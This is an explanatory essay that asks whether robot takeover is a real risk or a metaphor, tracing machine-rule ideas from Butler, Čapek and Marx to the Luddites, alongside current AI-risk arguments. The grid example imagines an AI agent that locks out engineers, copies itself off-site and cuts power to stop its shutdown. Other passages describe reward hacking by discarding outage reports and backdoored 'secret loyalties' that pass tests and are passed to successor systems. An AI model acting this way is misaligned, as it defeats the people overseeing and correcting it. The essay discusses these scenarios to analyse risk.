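# Is a robot takeover a real risk or a metaphor? The arguments and the evidence

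## What it would mean for machines to take over

A robot takeover is a hypothetical event in which machines come to decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. Some people who say "the robots are taking over" mean this literally, while others are only complaining about modern life. For two centuries people have used much the same words for at least four different claims, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

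"Robots", in the current debate, mostly means artificial intelligence (AI) software running in data centres. A *takeover* in the strict sense means that AI systems pursuing their own goals come to decide what happens, and people can no longer stop them. *Gradual disempowerment* means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as machines replace them, without any seizure of power. *Loss of control* covers both takeover and gradual disempowerment. *Rule through machines* means that some people use machines to gain power over others, so the rulers remain human. On the *metaphorical reading*, people who say that machines are taking over are expressing something else, such as fear of employers, markets or bureaucracy.

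### One electricity grid, four claims

Suppose a company runs a national electricity grid. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so the company already relies heavily on software.

In the takeover version, the company gives an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using other software) the job of balancing the grid. Engineers sometimes step in, which lowers the agent's measured performance each time. One night it changes the passwords, copies itself onto computers outside the control room and cuts power to the building where the engineers are trying to shut it down. Everybody else may well still have electricity. One captured grid would not amount to a takeover of the world, because the army could still blow up the substations. It would become one if the army could not do that, or if the army had been taken over in the same way.

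In gradual disempowerment, people lose control over time without an AI breaking into any system. For example, software proposes a schedule for a power grid every five minutes, and an engineer approves it. In the first year, the engineers check the calculations. Ten years later, they still sign every order, but each schedule rests on thousands of forecasts that no human can follow, the people who knew how to run the grid by hand have retired, and rejecting a proposal costs money that nobody can justify to the owners.

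Under rule through machines, the grid works perfectly and the ministry officials who run it keep full control. They tell the software to cut off the districts where the opposition lives, and it does. They no longer need a room full of technicians, who might refuse or call a journalist.

People may also say that the electricity grid "rules our lives" when machines have not taken it over. They run the washing machine at two in the morning because the tariff is lower then, and nobody at the call centre can explain the bill, but engineers can still override any decision the software makes. Their complaint is about the company's prices and the regulator that allows them, and it may be entirely fair.

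| Claim | Who ends up with power | Does a machine aim at it? | How fast does it happen? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI systems | Yes, at least as a means to its goals | Suddenly, in most scenarios | No, by definition |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems, or nobody in particular | It need not | Step by step, with no single moment of loss | Early on, yes; later, perhaps not |
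| Rule through machines | A few people | No; the rulers do | As fast as a coup or as slowly as a regime hardens | Sometimes, though rulers who need few helpers are harder to remove |
| Metaphorical reading | The employers, owners and officials who have it now | No | There is no event to time | Yes, by ordinary politics |

### Two definitions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals "call the shots" in the way that humans do on Earth today. By his definition, anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano, who co-invented a training method that made ChatGPT possible and later headed safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave this definition in Toronto in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on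 AI safety.

A takeover in this sense need not involve robots, hatred or any deaths. Christiano, who sees a high risk of takeover within three years, considers many deaths reasonably likely, but he would still regard a takeover that everyone survived as the end of human sovereignty. The comparison with present-day humans also implies that a takeover doesn't require total control. Humans are in charge of Earth because gorillas, for example, could not stop them from building a motorway, even though humans don't manage every forest or direct every gorilla's life.

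*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This is a condition of people, whereas Christiano describes the position of AI systems, so both could be true of the same world. If the example of the grid with the approval button is taken far enough, AI systems are calling the shots there too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route from the usual story of a sudden loss of control or a coordinated betrayal. They argue that people could lose their influence without any coordinated power-seeking, in which AI systems acquire resources, access or freedom from interference because these help with almost any goal. It would be enough for machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role that people now fill.

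This affects how to weigh the evidence. An experiment in which an AI system schemes against its operators is directly relevant to takeover but barely relevant to the case of the engineers with the approval button. A proof that AI systems always obey would reassure people about takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Such a proof would not reassure people in the opposition districts either, because the ministry wants its software to obey.

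Disempowerment also comes in degrees. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative when people stay well off, perhaps richer than now, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. They call it absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. On the grid, a household facing relative disempowerment still has its lights on, though most of the electricity goes to purposes no person chose, while one facing absolute disempowerment can no longer afford electricity.

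Under Christiano's definition, a takeover must be permanent, so one that people could reverse after a week would count only as an attempt. Kulveit and colleagues say that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", but that is a separate claim they have to argue for. A critic can accept that people are gradually losing influence over decisions and still think they could regain it.

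### Can a machine dominate anyone?

Suppose the schedules that the engineers approve without checking are excellent, and no customer ever suffers. It is not obvious that anything has gone wrong, but the political philosopher Philip Pettit's concept of *domination* explains why something might have.

Isaiah Berlin made famous the view that people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs them. Pettit objects that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A party that never uses this capacity still dominates. In Pettit's image, freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper who could shut one with little effort or penalty.

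Interference is also possible without domination. Jaarte explains in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* that a democratic state constantly interferes with people but does not dominate them so long as citizens can force it to take account of their interests.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies the idea to a future AI system far more capable than any person. Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent system would dominate citizens if they had no effective way to contest what it did. Legislatures routinely hand power to central banks and regulators, but they can monitor those bodies, judge their record and take the power back. Once the overseen party understands its overseers far better than they understand it, monitoring fails, and so do the other checks, which also depend on seeing what is going on. The grid engineers are in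 that position on a small scale, since they can still press "reject" but have no grounds for deciding when.

One objection is that only an agent can dominate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) says the weather dominates villagers only metaphorically, even though a storm can flatten their village and nobody can call it to account. Pettit himself, whom Jaarte quotes, holds that a dominating party "will always be an agent" and never just a system or a network. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, two philosophers Hamilton discusses, apply this to software. They argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will, and that government by algorithm might even leave people freer than government by officials with moods and prejudices. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge its decisions,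 because otherwise the algorithm may simply transmit the will of its creators.

Under that condition, the ministry dominates in the grid case, and the software is its instrument. Whether a takeover by software would count as domination is harder to decide, and depends largely on what counts as an agent. Pettit's followers usually require a general ability to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. Software has much of this ability if it keeps a working picture of the grid, picks actions that lead to its target and finds another way when someone blocks it, though philosophers disagree about whether such a system has beliefs in the full sense. It would not need to be malicious to dominate people. In Jaarte's example, a gentle giant who lives near an unprotected village dominates the villagers whatever his intentions, merely because he could interfere with them and they could do nothing about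 it.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into Pettit's theory, because there may be no single agent who dominates. Some theorists think domination doesn't require one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes labour republicans, who found domination in the structure of industrial capitalism as well as in particular bosses. It also cites present-day warehouses where an algorithm assigns the work and cuts the hours of slow workers, who typically have no way to contest it. Pettit's side replies that structures make domination possible, but it is agents who dominate.

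Jaarte looks for a position in between. In Jaarte's example, two chemical plants stand upriver from a fisherman. The waste from either plant is harmless alone, but together they would poison the fish. Without coordinating, each owner tells the fisherman that he must pay if he wants the dumping to stop, and he ends up paying one of them. Neither owner alone has the power to extract the money, but the two together have power over the fisherman. Jaarte is thinking of investors, who can frighten a government into dropping a policy without conspiring. Companies that each hand decisions to AI because their rivals do also seem to fit this pattern.

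A concept this broad faces what theorists call the problem of "cheap domination". If every pressure that people exert on one another counts, domination is everywhere and no longer worth complaining about. But if Jaarte or the labour republicans are even partly right, calling a machine takeover a metaphor no longer dismisses it. A woman who says the grid rules her life may really be dominated, by the company or by the market it sells in, and be mistaken only about what dominates her.

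### Agents, rewards and misalignment

Most of the AI systems in the current debate have a language model at their core. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, and can therefore write answers, plans and computer code. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, described how these models are trained in an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Developers assemble enormous quantities of computers and data, then use a procedure they understand to tune trillions of numbers, over and over. The resulting machine can hold a conversation, but nobody knows quite why. Because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line, there is no faulty line of code to correct when it does something unwanted. This account of training is fairly standard, and one can accept it while rejecting Soares's forecast.

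A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it in a browser or terminal and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. An agent running a power grid would use the same loop to read sensor data and issue switching orders for as long as its operators let it run.

Developers also shape behaviour by reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano co-invented, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. Where a task has a checkable result, an automatic test can supply the score instead. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the score, which may differ from what the designers intended. If developers reward the grid agent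 for a low number of reported outages, it may learn to prevent outages, but it may also learn to discard the reports. That would be *reward hacking*, getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. *Misalignment* is the broader term for any gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want.

A system can "pursue" a goal, in the sense used here, without having an inner life. A chess program pursues checkmate in the sense that, if its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. So far as anyone can tell, it experiences nothing, and it certainly bears the opponent no ill will. The grid agent could likewise lock out the engineers without feeling anything, because their interventions lower its score and locking them out raises it. Whether an AI system could be conscious is a serious question, but the engineers would be locked out whether or not the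 agent was conscious.

The same agent has no body and barely needs one, because switches, payments and messages already respond to software. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano's second lecture named cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns and novel weapons among the dangers of more powerful AI, along with the possibility that it could commandeer robots and other infrastructure. In that list, robots are equipment for software to seize. They would matter more over time, because turbines wear out and somebody has to make the chips. An AI system that controlled the grid would need either to keep people working for it or to have robots do the work.

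## What stories and theories of machine rule have been about

The idea that machines could keep people working for them is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, took the theory from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, and applied it to clocks and steam engines. It is good early evidence for the view that robot takeover is a metaphor, because much of what Butler calls the rule of machines is Victorian factory work.

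### Butler's machines and their servants

Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. People do for machines what natural selection did for animals, by copying the designs that serve them and dropping the rest. He suggests that watches might drive clocks to extinction, and he calls the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe a vestigial organ because it began as a broad foot that kept the hot bowl off the table. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves. Butler expects this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humanity, and machines will then be to people what people now are to horses and dogs.

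Butler expects the machines to treat people well. They cannot eat people, and they need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so each will depend on the other until machines can reproduce. But he thinks the servitude has already started, because every day more men are "bound down as slaves to tend them". He ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that readers who call this impossible are admitting that they are already slaves.

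Butler was probably not in a real panic, since he stopped to discuss pipes. But he kept returning to the idea and built part of a satirical novel on it, *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1872), about a hidden country whose people have scrapped every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The philosopher who persuaded them to do so fears how fast machines are changing, rather than any existing machine.

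A second philosopher in the novel replies that machines are only extra limbs, as a spade is an extension of the forearm. He grades his fellow citizens by horsepower and finds that only millionaires have a full set of limbs. In a preface, Butler traces this reply to a separate newspaper article he wrote, and says that it led him to a theory he believed to be quite sound. On this view, nobody has to fear machines themselves, but the poor have plenty to fear from rich people who own powerful ones.

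### Čapek's revolt of the workers

*The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces "robot" to *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour of serfs. The Austrian Empire abolished the system only after the revolutions of 1848, according to the word history *robot / android*, so the oldest people at the play's Prague premiere in 1921 could have remembered it. The playwright, Karel Čapek, had first thought of calling his artificial workers *Laboři*. In his account, translated in *Inventing Roboti*, his brother Josef, who was painting and had a brush in his mouth, mumbled that he should call them *Roboti*.

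In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an island factory makes robots from synthetic flesh and sells them for 150 dollars each. One robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, so manufacturers must buy robots or go bankrupt. When American workers revolt and smash the robots, people arm the robots against the workers. Governments then buy robots as soldiers, and in Madrid robot infantry fires on a crowd during a rebellion. The robots later organise and issue a manifesto that tells robots throughout the world to kill all humans, save the factories and go back to work. They spare one man, a builder called Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do.

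The play is clearly about workers. Its manifesto echoes the Communist one, and it opened a little over three years after the Russian Revolution. Čapek himself supported the metaphorical reading. He told his London critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in an online introduction to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. In 1935, after reading about a Soviet film in which mechanical robots trample the world, he protested in a newspaper column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people or rebel.

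We can take Čapek's word for what he meant, but not for what machines can do. He was writing about cogwheels and photocells, and had no special knowledge of what engineers would build ninety years later. The plot also works if the robots are literally robots. Stepney (2019) reads them this way, as a science fiction reader interested in how the play's world fits together.

Read literally, *R.U.R.* shows people losing power long before the siege of the island. Human births have stopped, and universities petition for a limit on robot production. The shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and the company's business manager says demand controls output, whatever the management wants. This is close to gradual disempowerment. The massacre in Madrid, where a government has robots shoot its opponents, is an example of rule through machines. The takeover comes last and is easy because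 the robots already do the work and hold the weapons.

### Domination without a rebel

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), half a century before Čapek, Karl Marx described machines that ruled workers without wanting anything. John Stuart Mill had doubted whether mechanical inventions had yet lightened anyone's daily toil, and Marx replied that owners never introduced them for that purpose. Suppose a man works twelve hours a day, and the goods his wages buy take other workers six hours to make. The owner gets the other six hours of his work for nothing. If machines then make bread and cloth cheaper, so that four hours cover his wages, the owner gets eight hours for nothing, and the man's work is no less tiring.

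A craftsman uses a tool, Marx writes, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". The machine sets the pace, and a worker who can't keep up loses his job. But the machine has no plans of its own, and the power belongs to its owner. Marx adds that workers, including the Luddites, took time to learn to attack the way owners used machines rather than the machines themselves.

If Marx is right, a change of owner should end the machine's rule. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought it would not. "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did," he wrote in *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964). His word *technique* covers machinery and every other method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether in a factory, an army, a school or an advertising agency. He argued that nobody really chooses between two methods once measurements show that one works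 better. When a new operation becomes feasible, surgeons perform it. A socialist planner picks the faster assembly line for the same reason as a capitalist. So technique rules the people at the top as well, and removing them changes little.

This is a much stronger claim than Marx's, and harder to believe in full, since many countries gave up child labour while it was still profitable. Ellul himself conceded, in a foreword to the American edition, that things would turn out as he described only if people abdicated their responsibilities. But he identified a way people could lose control without any human or machine taking it from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in their account of gradual disempowerment, though in theirs the more efficient method is to leave people out.

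The political theorist Langdon Winner reviewed this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and asked what remains of it without the idea that machines have a will. One thing that remains is what he called *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. For example, a power company with too many generators may advertise electric heating instead of closing a few power stations. Winner also reread Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature on the night it wakes, and Winner thought modern societies treated their technologies in much the same way, building them and then ignoring how they changed people's lives.

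He suggested that people disconnect some of their technology for a while to find out what they depend on. The suggestion helps to distinguish dependence on machines from a takeover by them. If a city switched off its traffic software for a month, commuters and the firm that sells the software would complain, and their complaints might be enough to get it switched back on. The city would then have learned something about its dependence, but all the resistance would have come from people, whereas in a takeover some of it would come from the software.

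### Capitalism, markets and bureaucracies

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has given the metaphorical reading its best-known modern form. In a 2021 interview with Ezra Klein, he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, because people worry about how companies will use the technology against them. His 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, made a related argument. It starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang writes that most people find this absurd, and suggests that technologists find it plausible because they already know entities that behave this way, such as start-ups that pursue growth above all else and never ask whether the goal makes sense.

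Chiang's explanation of why Silicon Valley worries is clever but thin. He points to a resemblance, which doesn't show that anyone got one idea from the other. Some of the people who worried earliest were far from Silicon Valley. Butler, for example, was a sheep farmer. Ellul, who disliked technological society at least as much as Chiang does, denied that capitalism was the root of the problem. Even people who agree that machine rule is a metaphor disagree about what it stands for.

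Chiang's practical point is stronger. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, he compares AI to a management consultancy. Executives who want to dismiss staff can hire consultants and then say they are only following expert advice, and an algorithm could provide the same excuse. Talk about machines that make decisions helps those executives by directing dismissed workers' anger at the software.

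In a 2023 essay for the Economist, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared language models to markets and bureaucracies. AI researchers jokingly draw the models as *shoggoths*, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiley-face mask. Farrell and Shalizi argue that markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths too, and that people have lived with them for centuries. A market compresses what millions of people know into a price. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a factory owner on another continent uses less of it without hearing about the mine. A bureaucracy compresses a person into a file with a category on it. Both systems do things no individual could, and neither can care about the people it harms. On their account, a language model is another such system, which compresses an enormous amount of human writing.

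In a 2025 *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Shalizi, Alison Gopnik and James Evans conclude that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They say people should ask the questions that print and markets once raised, such as who gains from the new technology and which institutions could keep it in check.

The comparison is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out that markets and bureaucracies consist of people, some of whom have protected others by refusing to cooperate. Clerks lose files on purpose, tax collectors look the other way, and workers strike. Large organisations can still do terrible things, but only while enough people go along with them. An organisation that runs on AI agents would need fewer such people, whether the software is classed as an "agent" or a "social technology".

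### Rulers who need fewer helpers

If the metaphorical reading is right, machines have only ever ruled people on behalf of owners and officials. More capable machines should then give owners and officials more power. The metaphor is therefore also a worrying forecast of people ruling others through machines.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came to this conclusion in 1950. In December 1948, a Dominican friar, Dominique Dubarle, had reviewed Wiener's book on the subject for the French newspaper Le Monde and wondered about a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect information about a whole population, treat politics as a game in which people respond in roughly predictable ways, and work out the state's best move. The state would become the best-informed player on every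 question. Dubarle thought this might lead to something worse than Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign.

Wiener quotes the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) but attributes the danger to people. He feared that such machines, "helpless by themselves", would let one person or a small group increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that leaders might govern as though they already had the machine, using techniques so indifferent to human possibilities that a machine might have designed them. He did not fear that the machine would take control of humanity by itself, because it was far too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose.

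Wiener was talking about the machines of 1950 in this answer. He says their inability to deal with the range of chance in human affairs had saved people *so far*. Sceptics sometimes quote the first half of the answer as if it settled the matter for good, but by 1960 Wiener was warning that a machine might pursue a badly chosen goal faster than its makers could stop it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the fact that nobody rules alone. Rulers need people to drive the tanks, run the ministries and keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. In August 1991, the commandos whom the coup plotters in Moscow were counting on declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work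 of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need to persuade, pay or frighten so many people.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone and follow orders that a human officer would recognise as illegal. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system, which would pass its tests and behave normally in the army or the civil service until the person it was loyal to needed it. If the system helped to train its successors, it might hide the same loyalty in them. Finally, a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack and design weapons, while everyone else had weaker ones.

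This argument is about what would be possible, and nobody has yet carried out a coup this way. It depends on AI systems that can replace the people a ruler relies on. A military coup of this kind would require large numbers of autonomous weapons or robots, although a president who only wanted to purge the tax office might need only software. Rival companies and states would also have reasons to interfere. Still, much historical evidence supports the main assumption, that rulers depend on obedience, and the argument doesn't require machines to have ambitions.

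A plotter who relies on AI systems to carry out a coup needs them to obey, and he cannot be certain that they will. If he replaces his soldiers with AI systems that then pursue something else, he has removed the people who could have stopped them. *R.U.R.* follows roughly this course. Some precautions would therefore help against both human coups and AI takeovers. An auditor who looks for hidden goals in a military AI system has the same job whether a company director put the goal there or it arose by accident in training. Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits, along with rules that AI systems must refuse to help with coups and that no single person should control the most capable systems.

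### What the origin of a fear can prove

Butler, Marx and Chiang together offer a good explanation of why people find machine rule so easy to believe in. People already have to obey bosses, fill in forms and keep up with production lines. But explaining why someone believes something does not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming it does the *genetic fallacy*. For example, a passenger may be afraid of flying because of a film he saw as a child, but if a mechanic then finds a crack in the wing, the film has no bearing on whether the plane will stay up.

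Still, it can be reasonable to ask where a fear came from. If the film is the passenger's only reason, he would be just as afraid on a sound aircraft, and realising this ought to calm him. It should also calm someone who believes in robot takeover only because of the *Terminator* films, or a technologist who believes in it only because his own company behaves like the strawberry machine. But someone who is sure that takeover *cannot* happen, because it sounds like science fiction, makes the same mistake, since he would be just as sure whether or not the machines were dangerous.

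A useful reason to expect or doubt a robot takeover would depend on what the machines are like. An argument based on which behavior is rewarded in training can turn out to be wrong about how training works, and an experiment can find that AI systems let their operators switch them off. Čapek could have written the same play whatever the truth about machines, so it isn't evidence for or against a takeover. The play can still suggest what to look for, such as governments that arm machines because they don't trust their own citizens.

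Stories can also make a future seem likelier than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely various events were in the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. Details in *R.U.R.* such as the gunboat, the string of pearls and the secret formula burned in a fireplace make the island easier to picture, but each one makes the play less likely to come true as a forecast.

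## Machine breaking and automation fears since 1811

Marx's remark that the Luddites attacked the wrong target was unfair to the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who began the movement in March 1811. They earned their living on knitting frames, which an English clergyman had invented more than two hundred years earlier, and they did not want to return to knitting by hand. They broke the frames of employers who, they believed, were using the machines to cut pay and ruin the trade.

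### What the Luddites broke

The movement covered three textile trades in three regions, which *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) treats separately. The knitters, or stockingers, had two main complaints. Some employers used wide frames to knit large pieces of cheap material, then cut these up and sewed them into shoddy stockings, whereas a proper stocking came off the frame in one piece. Some also hired "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. In February 1811 stockingers slipped into workshops and took the jack wires out of wide frames, which stopped the machines without wrecking them. On 11 March, after a peaceful gathering in Nottingham, men smashed frames in the nearby village of Arnold. The stockingers wanted employers to restore earlier wages and piece rates and charge less rent for frames.

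The croppers of the West Riding of Yorkshire had more to fear from machinery itself. A cropper used shears weighing forty or fifty pounds to cut the nap from woollen cloth and leave it smooth. The gig mill, which raised the nap, and the shearing frame, which cut it, both threatened this work. A law of Edward VI's reign had banned the gig mill. The shearing frame did the job less well than a good cropper, but a much less skilled worker could run it. In and around Manchester, the steam-powered loom threatened the weavers. These looms stood in large factories, so attackers needed a crowd, which often came from a food riot.

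Binfield doubts that machines were the main problem even then. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and the government's Orders in Council, which barred trade with France and its allies, had closed foreign markets to British cloth. A bad harvest in 1811 helped raise food prices. Stockingers could do nothing about the war or the harvest, but they could get to the knitting frames.

Orders went out in the name of Ned Ludd, the movement's imaginary leader. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces one from December 1811 that threatens death to anyone who informs on frame breakers and to any constable who makes enquiries. A reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest* offers £200 after masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs entered a knitter's house at Lenton, near Nottingham.

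The government sent 12,000 troops, a much larger force than Wellington had taken to Portugal and Spain in 1808, as the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) points out in *The machine breakers*. In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking or lace frame. The poet Lord Byron had opposed it in his first speech in the House of Lords.

The Yorkshire movement turned violent that spring. In April, Luddites attacked Rawfolds Mill but failed to get in. A cropper named George Mellor and several others later murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. In January 1813 the government brought 64 Luddites before a special court, according to the catalogue entry for the printed *Proceedings at York Special Commission, January 1813*. The charges went well beyond machine breaking, and the first trial was for burglary. The authorities hanged seventeen men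 and transported others to the colonies.

By then the worst was over, although frame breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and 1816. Binfield attributes the end of Luddism to soldiers and spies, but also to cheaper food, some concessions on pay and the repeal of the Orders in Council. He argues that machinery was not the main cause of the anger, since the anger subsided while the machines remained. That is reasonable, but the seventeen hangings would also have deterred people who did hate the machines.

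### Collective bargaining by riot

*Luddite* is now an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology, and scholars sometimes describe the original Luddites in similar terms. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how strongly people would resist it. He offers the Luddites as an example of revolt against technology, describing them as textile workers protesting against power looms. People may well resist AI, but power looms were a grievance mainly in and around Lancashire, and many Luddites did not object to the machines they smashed.

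Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that workers sometimes broke a machine to keep it out of their trade, but often did so to put pressure on its owner, which he called "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages, had no strike fund and mostly rented their frames from the firms that employed them. If they stopped work, the firm could give the frames to someone else, but nobody could knit on a broken frame. Miners had used the same method in Northumberland in the 1740s, when they burned machinery at the pithead and won a sizeable pay rise. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, attacked the mills of unpopular employers and also burned their haystacks, barns and dog kennels, which suggests that at least some of the destruction was meant to put pressure on the employers.

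Hobsbawm shows that workers opposed some labour-saving machines for their own sake but accepted others. In 1778–80, Lancashire machine breakers spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed larger ones suited only to factories. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble, but fought much later, when new typesetting machines threatened to downgrade them. Coal miners, though famously riotous, let employers introduce blasting because it did not change the position of the men at the coalface.

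Hobsbawm wrote the essay to defend the early labour movement, and some of its arguments are weaker than others. He takes the fact that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite as a sign of public sympathy, but death threats made in Ned Ludd's name may partly explain the silence. The evidence of sympathy is better in Rossendale, Lancashire, where merchants and manufacturers passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them. His theory also fits the stockingers better than the croppers, because a stockinger who won his dispute would go back to his frame, while a cropper had good reason to want no shearing frames at all.

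E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) put more weight on what workers believed they were owed. Thompson wanted to rescue the "Luddite cropper", among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He conceded that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking and their plots foolhardy, but he thought their hopes made sense given their own experience. Parliament was dropping old laws that limited who could enter a trade and which machines an employer could use, and workers saw this as taking away their rights. Thompson also thought Luddism came close to revolution, and a Yorkshire leaflet of 1812 did call on croppers and weavers to take up arms against human enemies and bring down "all Nobles and Tyrants". Malcolm Thomis, who published a history of the Luddites in 1970, was more sceptical that the movement came close to revolution.

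### Captain Swing and the threshing machine

In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines in the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Threshing grain by hand had given them work in winter, when there was little else to do. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* traces the grievance to Wimbledon in 1791, where a farmer bought a threshing machine and offered to thresh his neighbours' crops too. The labourers foresaw that they would lose work to the machine and talked of revenge.

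By then, farmers in many places had used threshing machines for decades without organised opposition. The riots came during a depression, as other waves of machine breaking had, and the rioters also demanded higher wages, lower tithes and the abolition of parish workhouses. Some farmers welcomed the destruction. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were putting their machines outdoors for the crowd to destroy. The home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to tell magistrates to stop advising farmers to give up their machines, which he wrote were "as much entitled to the protection of the Law" as other property.

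The courts hanged nineteen of the rioters and transported nearly five hundred to Australia. Hobsbawm still considered this probably the most successful episode of machine breaking. The labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won, but threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. He could not determine how much of this was due to the labourers and how much to farmers who had never much wanted the machines.

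### Ricardo changes his mind

Many educated people thought machine breakers had misunderstood economics. Griffin quotes the radical journalist William Cobbett, who told the Luddites in 1816 that wages saved in one trade would be spent on wages in another. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, had held the same view. He changed his mind in 1821, in a chapter on machinery added to the third edition of his main work, as Freni and Salvadori (2019) note in *Ricardo on machinery*.

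In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 goes to wages each year. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, giving him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, only £5,500 is left for wages. If the machine continues to earn him £2,000 a year, he loses nothing, even though the amount he can spend on wages has fallen by more than half.

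Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machines often harmed them did not rest on "prejudice and error", but he still would not discourage machinery. He thought that in practice machines arrive gradually, and that cheaper goods let the machines' owners save and invest more, which eventually creates new demand for workers. He also thought that a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad, and that this capital would then employ nobody at home.

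The Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a research summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attributes Ricardo's change of mind to the collapse he had witnessed in handloom weavers' wages. *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), says only that the textile industry was the likely reason. Ricardo doesn't mention the weavers in the chapter and relies on the arithmetic.

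### Engels' pause

The example shows that machines can make workers worse off. Whether they did so in Britain is a question about wages, which economic historians have debated for generations. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared the most widely used figures. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s just as it was ending.

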